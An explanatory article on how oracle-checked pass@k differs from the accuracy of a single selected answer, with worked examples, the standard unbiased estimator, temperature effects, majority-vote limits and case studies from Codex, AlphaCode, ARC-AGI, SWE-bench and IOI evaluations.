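# Oracle-checked pass@k and deployable answer selection as measures of capability

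## What do pass@k and selected accuracy each count?

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of a language model's k attempts is correct. Selected accuracy is the share of problems for which the system's single final answer is correct. Researchers report both for mathematics, programming and other tasks in which an answer is clearly right or wrong. When both come from the same attempts, pass@k is never lower than selected accuracy and is often much higher.

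Several attempts are worth having because a language model can give different answers to the same question. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software uses those probabilities to choose one with some randomness. One complete answer produced this way is a sample, or attempt. For a system that works through many steps with tools, a sample is one complete run. Repeated sampling means drawing many samples for the same problem.

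A checker is any procedure that marks a sampled answer right or wrong, such as an answer key, a suite of tests that runs a program on chosen inputs, or a proof checker. An oracle is a checker that has the ground truth and that the system could not consult in use. Some settings give limited access to the real checker; for example, programming contests may accept a few submissions per problem. A selector is the rule by which a system picks one of its samples using only the information it has at that moment. It might return the most common answer, use a second model to score the candidates, or run any tests the user supplied.

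### Four problems, ten samples each

Suppose a model draws ten samples on each of four problems. On problem A, nine are correct. On B, four are correct and the six wrong answers all differ from one another. On C, two are correct, five agree on the same wrong answer, and the other three each give a different wrong answer. On D, none is correct.

| Problem | Correct samples | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass@10 | Majority vote |
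|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | right |
| B | 4 of 10 | 40% | 97.6% | 100% | right |
| C | 2 of 10 | 20% | 77.8% | 100% | wrong |
| D | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% | wrong |
| All four | 15 of 40 | 37.5% | 68.8% | 75% | 50% |

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample is correct, averaged over the problems. Here it is 37.5%, which is the accuracy a user who asks once can expect. Pass@10 is 75%, since only D has no correct sample among its ten. A majority vote returns the answer that occurs most often. It gets A right, and also B, where four samples give the correct answer and the other six disagree with each other. It gets C wrong because the most common answer there is incorrect. The vote's selected accuracy is therefore 50%.

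The recovered share is selected accuracy minus pass@1, divided by pass@k minus pass@1. In the example, it is (50 − 37.5) / (75 − 37.5), or one third. Sampling ten times made a gain of 37.5 points possible, and the vote achieved 12.5 of them. A selector that does only as well as a random pick scores zero, one that does worse scores below zero, and one that always finds a correct sample when there is one scores 100%. The ratio is unstable when pass@k is barely above pass@1, because the denominator is close to zero.

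Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, call the same quantity "oracle-gap recovery". They had the model GPT-5.4 nano attempt SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software repositories with hidden tests as the checker. A single run solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of eight runs produced a correct patch for 79.0%. Their selector, in which models first reject weak patches and then compare the remaining ones in pairs, reached 76.4%, a recovered share of 78.3%. That share depends partly on luck, because the 67.0% comes from one separate run and not from the average of the eight. If that run had scored two points higher, the share would have been 74%.

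Ten failures on problem D do not show that the model is unable to solve it, since a model with a one-in-ten chance per sample fails ten times in a row about 35% of the time. As k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any chance of solving, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues point out that at any finite k, the misses include both problems the model cannot solve and problems it missed by bad luck. Doubling their budget from eight runs to sixteen raised the oracle's score only from 79.0% to 79.2%, which suggests a ceiling but does not prove one.

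Some papers now also report pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, which bears on whether a user can rely on the system every time. In the example, pass^5 is only 12.5%, because half of the ways to pick five of A's ten samples avoid its one error, and no other problem has five correct samples. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports per-attempt accuracy, pass@4 and pass^4 from the same four samples per problem, for models that reason with the help of a logic solver. Before the training the paper proposes, its smallest model scored 85.6%, 97.0% and 64.1% on these measures, respectively.

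### Estimating pass@k

Drawing five samples per problem and checking whether any is correct gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of pass@5. On problem C, five samples picked at random from the ten would miss both correct ones 22% of the time, and the problem would then count as a failure.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper with which OpenAI introduced its programming model Codex, gave the estimator that is now standard. Draw n samples, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. Then compute, for each problem,

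1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over the problems. C(a, b) stands for the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked at random from the n, without putting any back, are all wrong. For problem B with k = 5, there are 252 ways to choose five samples from ten, and 6 of those ways use wrong samples only. The chance of failure is 6/252, or 2.4%, and B contributes 97.6%. For C, 56 of the 252 choices are all wrong. A has a single wrong sample, which cannot fill five places, so it contributes 100%.

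The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole experiment would equal the true value. This is because any k samples chosen blindly from n independent ones are themselves k independent samples, and the formula averages over every such choice. Algebraically, if each sample is correct with probability p, then c follows a binomial distribution, and the expected value of C(n−c, k)/C(n, k) is (1 − p)^k, the chance that k fresh samples all fail. Chen and colleagues used n = 200 for values of k up to 100. With n = k, as for pass@10 in the example, the formula reduces to a yes or no for each problem, which is still unbiased but less precise than with a larger n.

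Estimating p by c/n and plugging that into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives a pass@k that is too low on average. For problem B it gives 1 − 0.6^5, or 92.2%, where the unbiased figure is 97.6%. For C it gives 67.2% against 77.8%, and for the four problems together 64.9% against 68.8%. The plug-in formula treats each of the n samples as if it were put back before the next draw, so the same wrong sample can come up twice and five draws may cover only three or four different attempts. Because (1 − p)^k is a convex function of p, random error in the estimate of p raises the estimated failure rate on average. Chen and colleagues found that a small shortfall remained even with n more than five times k. The shortfall shrinks as n grows, so a team that draws more samples gets a higher score from the same model.

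A cruder shortcut overestimates pass@5 instead. Putting the benchmark's average of 37.5% into the formula gives 1 − 0.625^5, or about 90%, even though pass@10 on these problems is only 75%. The calculation treats all four problems as equally hard, so it effectively counts some of A's successes toward D.

### Why many samples favour a higher temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so repeated samples are the same. Higher temperatures give less probable tokens a larger chance. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures produce a more varied set of samples, and pass@k counts only whether the set contains a correct answer.

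Slocum and colleagues (2025) observe in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that, for a single problem, the temperature with the highest success rate for one sample is also the best for any number of samples. If p is the chance that one sample is correct, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This rises with p, so the temperature with the largest p is best at every k, and variety among wrong answers doesn't improve pass@k.

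The shift comes from averaging over problems that respond differently to temperature. Suppose that a higher temperature reduces A's correct samples from 9 to 7 out of ten and raises D's from 0 to 1, while B and C stay at 4 and 2. Pass@1 falls from 37.5% to 35%, but pass@5 rises from 69% to 81% and pass@10 from 75% to 100%. A's pass@5 and pass@10 don't fall, because any five of its ten samples still include a correct one. D's single correct sample raises its pass@5 from 0 to 50% and its pass@10 from 0 to 100%.

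Real benchmarks may not behave like this. In *When Does the Best Sampling Temperature Rise with the Budget?*, Jeong (2026) proves that the best temperature cannot fall as k grows if raising the temperature helps low-success problems proportionally more (or hurts them less) and if the score has a single peak as temperature varies. Without the first condition, the best temperature can fall. In one constructed case, on a temperature scale from 0 to 1, it falls from 1 for a single sample to about 0.72 for three. These results are theoretical, and Jeong ran no models.

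In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) tested four models on three benchmarks, typically with 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. They define a question's hardness as the number of samples needed for about a 63% chance of solving it, and show that extra sampling at budget k helps most on questions with a hardness near k. Models almost always fail much harder questions and solve much easier ones, whatever the settings. In the running example, C has a hardness of about 4.5, and pass@5 depends mostly on C. Each fixed temperature fell about 10% behind the best possible mix of temperatures at one budget or another, but tuning a single temperature to the budget recovered most of that loss.

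Pass@1 and pass@100 give weight to different problems, and when each is measured at its own best temperature, they also come from different sets of samples. This complicates the best-known comparison of the two.

### From pseudocode to Codex

*SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) introduced to this literature the practice of grading a program generator by the share of problems it solves within a limited number of tries. The task was to turn pseudocode, a line-by-line description in English, into a working C++ program. A translation model generated up to 100 versions of each line, and a search procedure tried combinations of them. Each trial allowed one compilation and one run on a few public tests. The system then had to output one program, which was tested on hidden tests as well. Kulal and colleagues called the share of problems solved "success rate at B", where B is the number of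 trials. This is a selected accuracy, with the public tests as the selector.

Taking the top translation of every line, with no search, produced a working program in 17.8% of cases on unseen problems and 30.7% on pseudocode from unseen writers. The oracle figures, reported separately, were 55.2% and 71.4%. These are the most that a search with unlimited trials could have reached, because in the remaining programs at least one line had no correct version among its candidates. *Graph-based, Self-Supervised Program Repair from Diagnostic Feedback* (2020) lists the system's results with 100 trials as 34.2% and 53.7%, which is roughly half of the possible gain over using no search.

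*Semantic Scaffolds for Pseudocode-to-Code Generation* (2020) uses the same dataset but counts the problems solved within B attempts. Each attempt compiles a program and runs the test cases, and a problem is solved if the program passes all of them. This definition no longer separates public tests from hidden ones. A year later, Chen and colleagues credited the 2019 work with "the pass@k metric" and described it as drawing k samples and counting a problem as solved if any of them passes the unit tests, a definition that no longer required submitting a single program.

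"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" notes that pass@k can be read as the result of picking the best of k samples with "an oracle with prior knowledge of the unit tests". It also measures performance in the practical case of an autocomplete tool, where the user has written no tests and wants to see one suggestion.

Chen and colleagues tested Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on standalone functions, on HumanEval. The benchmark has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. With one sample per problem, Codex-S solved 37.7%. With 100 samples and the oracle, it solved 77.5%. Without the oracle, picking the sample with the highest mean log-probability (the average log of the probability the model gave each token) solved 44.5%. This recovered 6.8 of the 39.8 points gained with the oracle, or about 17%. Picking by the sum of the log-probabilities,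 without dividing by length, could do slightly worse than a random pick. Ranking programs by how well a second model could reconstruct the problem description from them beat a random pick but did worse than mean log-probability.

Chen and colleagues report inconsistent temperatures for these figures. The chart caption gives 0.8 for all samples, but the text on Codex-S gives 0 for pass@1 and 1 for pass@100. Elsewhere they report 32.2% for a single sample from the 12-billion-parameter Codex-S at 0.8, which is inconsistent with 37.7% at the same setting. The 37.7% is probably the temperature-zero result. They also report that ranking by log-probability beats a random pick by 11.6 points on average, which fits a baseline near 32% much better than one near 38%. Using 32.2% as the baseline raises the recovered share from 17% to 27%, so 17% is best taken as the low end of a range. With either baseline,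 the selector failed to recover most of the gain.

Chen and colleagues nonetheless took the 77.5% as a sign that heuristic ranking could find the accurate samples. Their results on a second benchmark, APPS, suggest that a selector needs better information than the model's confidence in its text. Each APPS task description includes three worked input-output examples, which a system is allowed to use as tests. On the introductory problems, a single Codex sample was correct 4.1% of the time, and at least one of 1,000 samples was correct on 25.0% of problems. A random pick from the samples that passed the three examples was correct on 22.8%, a recovered share of 89%. All of these samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.6, so the HumanEval difficulty does not arise.

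HumanEval and APPS are different problem sets, so the comparison between them is loose. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (Hu, 2026) avoids this problem by applying several selectors to one fixed pool: five programs per problem from a Qwen model on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, with three repetitions totaling 2,888 cases. The first program in each pool was correct in 72.33% of cases. Letting the same model read the five programs and choose one gave 75.83%, a net gain from fixing 199 failures and replacing 98 correct answers with wrong ones. Choosing with the public tests gave 80.47%. The oracle, which counts a case as solved if any of the five programs passes the official grader, gave 84.07%, and Hu marks that row as not deployable. Since all four scores come from the same programs, the last two differ only in whether the choice could use the public tests or the official grader.

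## When may a system consult the checker while it works?

Pass@k describes what a user would receive only if the system can run the checker itself, discard failed attempts and return one that passes. For any benchmark, this depends on whether the checker's signal would still be available and practical to obtain when the system is in use and nobody knows the answer.

Each part of this test rules out some checks. A check that covers less than the benchmark's checker does not give the same signal. Tests a programmer writes after fixing a bug arrive too late to help find the fix. A check may exist in principle but take more computing or expert time than the answer is worth. An answer key exists only for problems somebody has already solved, but some people get the signal without a key. An attacker, for example, can see whether an attack worked.

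In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem on five benchmarks. They classed three as automatically verifiable: formal proofs, which the Lean proof checker verifies; programming-contest problems, which come with hidden tests; and repairs to real software, which they graded with the project's unit tests. They wrote that in such domains a higher pass@k translates directly into better performance. The other two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, contain mathematics word problems with an answer key. This classification depends on whether software can mark an answer, not on whether a user would have that software and the tests it runs. Of the three verifiable benchmarks, only the formal-proof one clearly passes the access test.

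### Proof checkers

Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step without comparing the proof to a known one. A system can write thousands of attempted proofs of a theorem that nobody has proved, check each with Lean and return the first that passes. Selected accuracy then equals pass@k, and the recovered share is 100%. If every attempt fails, the system can report that it has no proof, whereas a system without a checker would return a wrong one.

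Brown and colleagues tried this on 130 formalized mathematics problems. With enough samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, proved more of them than the much stronger GPT-4o did with one attempt at each. A user could have gotten the same result by paying for the extra samples.

Lean confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to judge whether that statement captures the original question. Ganguly and colleagues describe this problem for models that use a logic solver. If a model leaves out a premise, reverses an implication or encodes a different problem, the solver will return a valid result for the wrong question. The model may also write assumptions that contradict each other, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. They therefore count a claim as proved only if the solver also finds the assumptions consistent.

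Repeated sampling can make this worse. Suppose a model writes a new formal statement with every attempt, and the system returns the first statement and proof that pass. A wrong statement that is easy to prove will often pass before a right one that is hard to prove. Choosing one statement before sampling starts, and having a person read it, prevents this. Formal proof benchmarks do so by supplying the statement.

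In the conceptual paper *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) adds that a check can confirm a proposed answer without showing that the answer is complete. Substituting x = 2 into x² = 4 confirms that 2 is a solution but does not show that −2 is missing, so substitution is only a partial check for a user who wants all the solutions.

When a model writes a whole mathematics paper, the time a person needs to check it depends on whether it comes with a formal proof. If there is a complete Lean proof, a mathematician needs to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim; otherwise, someone has to referee the whole argument.

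### Examples that come with the task

Some tasks come with a partial checker. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a benchmark that the researcher François Chollet published in 2019, shows a few pairs of small input and output grids, typically three. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input, whose output is hidden. Because the example pairs are part of the puzzle, a system may test candidate rules against them any number of times.

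In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt built a program search on this, using the model GPT-4o. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Show GPT-4o the example pairs and ask for a Python program that turns each input into its output.
2. Repeat this until there are thousands of programs for the puzzle.
3. Run every program on the example inputs and compare the results with the example outputs.
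4. Ask GPT-4o to debug the most promising of the programs that failed, and run the new versions too.
5. Select programs by how well they did on the examples, run them on the new input and submit the resulting grids.

No step uses the hidden output, so the search would work just as well on a puzzle that nobody had solved. On the leaderboard, the system scored 43% on 100 unpublished puzzles and 42% on 400 public ones, lower than the 50% in the title of Greenblatt's own account, *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. GPT-4o scored 5% and 9% on the same two sets when asked directly for the output grid, with one attempt. The filter does not explain the whole difference, because Greenblatt's system also wrote programs instead of grids, repaired some of those programs and had a second attempt.

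The examples are a weaker check than the hidden output. Suppose the rule is to mirror each grid from left to right, and every example input happens to look the same when flipped top to bottom. A program that rotates the grid by 180 degrees then also passes every example, but it gives the wrong grid on a new input without that symmetry.

The organizers allow a second attempt for such cases. *MADIL* (2025), a paper on another program-search method for ARC, notes that the ARC Prize competition lowered the number of attempts to two. When ARC Prize (2025) launched a harder second version of the benchmark, it applied the same limit to people and AI systems. It explained in the launch post, quoted in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, that some tasks are ambiguous and require two guesses.

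Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* page calls this rule "pass@2", as the launch post does. The label fits a model that draws two samples and submits both, but it is misleading for a system that draws thousands and submits two. In the terms used here, Greenblatt's pass@k would be the share of puzzles for which at least one of the thousands of programs gave the right grid. His 43% is the success rate with two selected answers. It is probably a little higher than it would be with one, because the grader accepts either grid, while a user would have to choose between them.

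The best entry in the 2020 ARC competition scored 20%, but Chollet and colleagues report that an ensemble of all the entries could reach 49%. If a puzzle counted as solved whenever any entry solved it, the 49% is a pass@k score with entries in place of samples, and the ensemble would need a way to pick the right entry for each puzzle to reach it.

Cost also limits this kind of search. Chollet and colleagues estimated that an approach like Greenblatt's could reach 85% by generating, testing and debugging about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. All these checks would be legitimate, because the system is allowed to use the examples, but few users would pay for them. Chollet and colleagues therefore argue that a score should be attributed to an approach and its computing budget together, not to the approach alone.

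Later searches scored higher at a much lower cost. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) lists one that reached 77.1% on the original benchmark at an estimated $2.56 per puzzle, and another that wrote its candidate rules in English and reached 79.6%. The second version of ARC-AGI leaves out puzzles that a brute-force program search could solve, according to Epoch AI. By default, ARC Prize now tests new models on both versions without code execution or any surrounding system, so no outside program runs candidates on the examples to produce those scores.

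### A judge with a limit on submissions

Programming contests hide most of their tests but let entrants submit programs to be checked against them a limited number of times. The contest's server runs each program on the hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Problem descriptions usually include one or two example tests that entrants can run themselves.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a measure for this setting called n@k, the share of problems a system solves when it draws k samples per problem and submits n of them. The system may choose the n samples using only information that a contestant would have. Pass@k is k@k, where the system submits every sample, and selected accuracy is 1@k.

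Allowing a second submission can raise a system's score substantially. In the four-problem example from the previous section, majority vote solved A and B but not C, where five samples agreed on a wrong answer and two gave the right one. If the system may submit its two most common answers, it also solves C. Its score rises from 50% (1@10) to 75% (2@10), which equals its pass@10.

AlphaCode, which Li and colleagues built at DeepMind, generated up to a million programs per problem, narrowed them down in two stages, and submitted at most ten.

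- **Filtering.** The system ran every program on the example tests and discarded those that failed, which removed about 99%. For roughly one problem in ten, no program passed. For many others, thousands or tens of thousands remained.
- **Clustering.** A separately trained model wrote new test inputs from the problem description. The system ran the remaining programs on these inputs and grouped together those that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest.

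The second stage doesn't need the correct outputs for the new inputs, because it only compares programs with each other. Li and colleagues suggest that it works because incorrect programs fail in many ways, while correct ones tend to behave alike.

On 117 validation problems, the largest model solved 21.0% with 1,000 samples per problem and 34.2% with a million, submitting at most ten programs per problem. Clustering accounted for 2.4 percentage points of the 34.2%. On the separate test set, the model solved 29.6% with 100,000 samples. When the ten programs were picked at random without filtering, drawing more samples didn't help, because ten random picks from a million are no better than ten samples. Even with filtering and clustering, the solve rate remained far below pass@k.

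Li and colleagues also tabulate Codex results on APPS. On interview-level problems, a single sample solved 0.14% and all 1,000 samples solved 3.70%. Filtering the 1,000 samples to one program that passed the examples solved 2.64%, or 70% of the possible gain, and filtering them to five solved 3.23%, or 87% of the gain. Filtering lowered the score of a small version of AlphaCode on introductory problems, where five programs filtered from 1,000 solved 14.4% and five unfiltered samples solved 17.7%.

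Li and colleagues then entered AlphaCode in simulations of ten real contests. With at most ten submissions per problem, it used an average of 2.4 per solved problem, and 54.3% of participants ranked above it. In later runs without that limit, it used an average of 28.8 per solved problem, and 48.8% ranked above it. The contest rules permitted the extra submissions but penalized wrong ones.

Brown and colleagues used the same contest problems, CodeContests, but checked every sample against the hidden tests. For Gemma-2B, a small open model, the success rate rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. In AlphaCode's notation, the 7.1% is a 10,000@10,000 rate. No contestant could submit that many programs in practice, so it is not a contest result. Li and colleagues had introduced their submission limit partly to stop systems from checking an unreasonable number of programs against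 the hidden tests.

A system can also learn from each submission before it makes the next. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a method designed for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for individual programmers. The contest allows 50 submissions per problem and divides each problem into subtasks worth part of the points. After each submission, the entrant sees the score for each subtask.

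Ficek and colleagues' method runs for five rounds. In each round, the model writes up to 200 programs. The system compiles them and, before any are scored, picks ten that differ from one another. The contest judge then scores those ten. In the next round, the model writes new programs using the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs. Ficek and colleagues tested two models built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3, the small Nano-CC and the large Ultra-CC, on the 2025 IOI problems.

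| IOI 2025 score, out of 600 | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 291 | 304 |
| One round: 200 samples, 10 submissions | 360.6 | 343.9 |
| 200 samples, all marked by the judge | 461 | 505 |
| Five rounds: up to 1,000 samples, 50 submissions | 468.2 | 502.0 |

The third row is an oracle score, the best result among all 200 programs for each subtask. Picking ten of 200 without feedback recovered about 41% of the possible gain for Nano-CC but only 20% for Ultra-CC. Although Ultra-CC had more good programs among its 200, the selection found fewer of them.

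Five rounds brought both models close to their oracle score for 200 samples. The later rounds added up to 800 new programs and 40 more submissions, and the feedback changed what the models wrote, so the gain did not come from better selection from the same pool. The pass@k formula does not apply to such a process because it assumes independent samples. The table does not show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from the extra submissions.

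More detailed feedback may help a model more. In the team contest ICPC, the judge reports only whether a program passed all the tests. The five rounds raised the average number of ICPC problems solved, out of 12, from 8.6 to 9.4 for Nano-CC and from 9.0 to 9.6 for Ultra-CC. Ficek and colleagues suggest that these gains levelled off sooner because a pass-or-fail result gives the model less information than a set of subtask scores.

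They also ran an adapted system on the 2026 IOI problems during the contest, under the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants. The system used up to 760 Nvidia GB300 processors and scored 535.4, against 498.27 for the best human entrant. The run was unofficial, and the organizers did not supervise it. Five later runs of the standard method on the same problems scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the lowest was slightly below the best human score.

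Scores that rely on the contest judge are fair measures of contest performance, since every entrant may use it. But the judge exists because the organizers prepared tests for problems they could already solve. A company that needs an algorithm for a new problem has no such judge, so the relevant measure is how often the system can select a correct answer by itself.

### Tests that come from the fix

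SWE-bench, the source of Sunkaraneni and colleagues' software repair tasks, uses tests that a developer would not yet have while fixing the issue. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the benchmark from pull requests, which are sets of changes that developers propose to a project on GitHub. They started with about 90,000 pull requests from 12 Python projects and kept those that the project had accepted, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests.

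Next, they applied only the test changes from each pull request and ran the tests. They then applied the rest, which contains the fix, and ran the tests again. A task stayed in the benchmark only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. This left 2,294 tasks, with an average of nine such fail-to-pass tests each. SWE-bench Lite contains 300 of the more self-contained tasks.

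The model receives the issue text and the project's code and must produce a patch. The grader applies the patch, then runs the fail-to-pass tests and other tests (a median of 51) that check whether existing features still work. The patch succeeds only if all the tests pass.

The fail-to-pass tests come from the same pull request as the real fix, so a developer working on the open issue would not have them. The project's existing tests are available, but they already pass before the fix. Running them can help catch a patch that breaks something, but passing them is not evidence that the patch resolves the issue.

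Brown and colleagues ran DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite with tools for searching and editing the code. Each of its 250 attempts per issue was a complete run of many steps. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with a single attempt, and 56% when an issue counted as solved if at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded. They compared the 56% with 43%, the best published single-attempt result at the time.

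For 56% of the issues, at least one of 250 patches would have passed tests that nobody had written when the issue was open. The system had no rule for finding that patch, so the 56% was not deployable. A maintainer would have received up to 250 patches for each issue, while the 43% system delivered one.

The same problem affects their cost comparison. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the issues for $10.80 in total, while a single attempt by GPT-4o solved 24.0% for $39 and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. The $10.80 covers writing five patches per issue but not choosing among them.

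Brown and colleagues recognize that finding the correct sample is half of the task, and they devote much of their paper to it. They also warn that software tests can be unreliable. On 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same patch could pass on one run and fail on the next, though the results were similar without those problems. That warning concerns the tests' accuracy, but even perfect tests would not have made the 56% score achievable in deployment, because the system could not have run them.

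Jimenez and colleagues drew this distinction for another part of the benchmark. In one experiment, they gave models the files that the real fix had changed. They called this the "oracle" setting and described it as less realistic, since an engineer may not know in advance which files to change. Claude 2 solved 4.8% of the issues with these files and 1.96% with files chosen by a search tool. The fail-to-pass tests come from the same fix as the oracle's list of files.

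Software repair can pass the access test under other conditions. If a team writes a failing test before it asks for the fix, the system can run that test on every patch, and its success is deployable to the extent that the test captures the problem. A system can also write its own tests or compare patches with each other. The selector of Sunkaraneni and colleagues recovered about 78% of the possible gain without the hidden tests. But it chose among eight runs of a model that solved 67% of its tasks in one run. Choosing among 250 patches from a model that solves 16% is probably much harder, because only a few patches will be right for many of the issues.

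### Answer keys

For GSM8K and MATH, Brown and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample's final answer matched the answer key. This check is a pure oracle, because a system that could consult the key would not need samples.

Errors in the answer key also affect pass@k. Brown and colleagues drew 10,000 samples from Llama-3-70B-Instruct for each of 128 GSM8K problems. The model failed on only one problem, and the key's answer to that problem was wrong.

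The 130 Lean problems are formal versions of problems from the MATH dataset. Whether a system may consult the checker while it works on this kind of problem therefore depends on the task, which can be to prove a formal statement or to produce a number that matches a key.

| Case | Who holds the checker | When it is available | How often the system may use it | What pass@k means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
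| Lean, with a statement that a person has checked | Anyone with the software | During the work | As often as the budget allows | Delivered success |
| Lean, with a statement that the model wrote | Anyone with the software | During the work | As often as the budget allows | Proofs of something; a person must still compare the statement with the question |
| Example pairs in an ARC-AGI puzzle | The user, as part of the task | During the work | As often as the budget allows | For the examples, delivered; for the hidden output, an upper limit beyond two attempts |
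| Judge of a programming contest | The organizers | During the contest | Up to the submission limit, 50 per problem at the IOI | Delivered success if k is within the limit; above it, an upper limit |
| Fail-to-pass tests in SWE-bench | The benchmark's authors, who took them from the real fix | After the fix | Never | An upper limit for any selector |
| Answer key | The benchmark's authors | At grading | Never | An upper limit for any selector |

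## How much is lost when the system must choose by vote?

When answers can be checked only against an answer key, a deployed system must choose among its samples without checking them. The simplest method is a majority vote, which many papers call self-consistency. Brown and colleagues measured how far majority voting falls short of pass@k on 128 problems from the MATH dataset, with up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

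Pass@k was 82.9% with 100 samples per problem and 98.44%, or 126 of the 128 problems, with 10,000. It rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of samples. Brown and colleagues tried three selectors on the same samples: a plain vote, the sample that a reward model (a model trained to score answers) rated highest, and a vote weighted by those scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, the largest improvement for any selector was from 40.50% to 41.41%, a gain of about one problem, to 53. For another 73 problems, the model had produced the right answer at least once, but the system would have returned a wrong one.

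The 41.41% comes from only 128 problems, so as an estimate for all of MATH it has a standard error of about four points, which is far too small to explain a gap of 57 points.

The extra 9,900 samples per problem raised pass@k by the equivalent of about 20 problems but barely improved the selectors' results. A right answer that usually takes more than 100 samples to appear makes up less than about 1% of the model's answers, so it can win a vote only if every wrong answer is even rarer.

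### Why the vote levels off

For a given problem, model and set of sampling settings, each possible answer has a fixed probability of appearing in a sample. By the law of large numbers, each answer's share of the votes approaches that probability as the number of samples grows, so the vote eventually returns the model's most likely answer. The vote's chance of being right therefore approaches 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Across a benchmark, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of problems whose most likely answer is right. More samples do not change that limit, but pass@k keeps rising because a problem counts as solved if the right answer appears in any sample, even if that answer is unlikely.

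Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved this result in *Inference Scaling Laws*, defining the probability of an answer as the summed probability of every chain of reasoning that ends in it. They also showed that expected accuracy approaches its limit exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. A vote weighted by a reward model has a similar limit, but each chain also counts in proportion to its score. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit of the plain vote the "modal ceiling", after the mode, or most common value.

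The number of samples a vote needs to settle on one problem depends on how far the most likely answer leads the second most likely. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), the paper on Google's mathematics model Minerva, notes that accuracy from voting levels off while pass@k keeps improving. It gives a rough upper limit on the number of samples needed to identify the most likely answer with 95% confidence, which is 4 divided by the square of the lead. A lead of ten percentage points needs up to 400 samples, and a lead of two points up to 10,000.

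Suppose that a model gives the correct answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and that the remaining 30% of its samples all give different wrong answers. The chance that the vote is right is the total probability of every split of the votes in which the correct answer comes first, with ties divided equally. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) writes out the general formula. For this problem it gives:

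| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the vote is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 6 | 88% | 37% |
| 10 | 97% | 35% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 20% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 11% |
| 400 | nearly 100% | 0.8% |

A few votes help at first because the scattered answers rarely repeat, so they seldom win. That leaves two main answers, and the wrong one is more common. With few samples, the correct answer can still come first by luck, but each additional vote makes that less likely. An evaluator who compared one sample with ten would conclude that voting helps on this problem, but comparing one sample with 100 would show that it does serious harm.

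### Winning with less than half the votes

If the model instead gave the correct answer 40% of the time and the leading wrong answer 30%, the vote would be right about 89% of the time with 100 samples and almost always with 1,000, even though most samples would be wrong. Because the winning answer can have less than half the votes, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "plurality vote" to "majority vote" in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*.

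The outcome therefore depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gets each of two problems right 30% of the time. On the first, 40% of samples agree on one wrong answer, while on the second, every wrong answer is different. Pass@k is the same for both at every k, because it depends only on the 30%. With enough samples, the vote is almost always wrong on the first and almost always right on the second. Even an exact pass@k curve cannot show which kind of problem a benchmark contains.

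Variety among wrong answers can thus decide a vote, although it does not affect pass@k on a single problem. It is less clear whether a system should try to increase this variety. Bay and Yearick recommend spreading the answers out, for example with a higher temperature, varied prompts or a mixture of models, instead of drawing more samples. They propose an experiment to test whether this raises the limit but have not run it. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) argues that there is no systematic reason for voting to improve, because the change may take votes from the correct answer as easily as from the leading wrong one. Either can happen, and measurements are needed to show which is more common.

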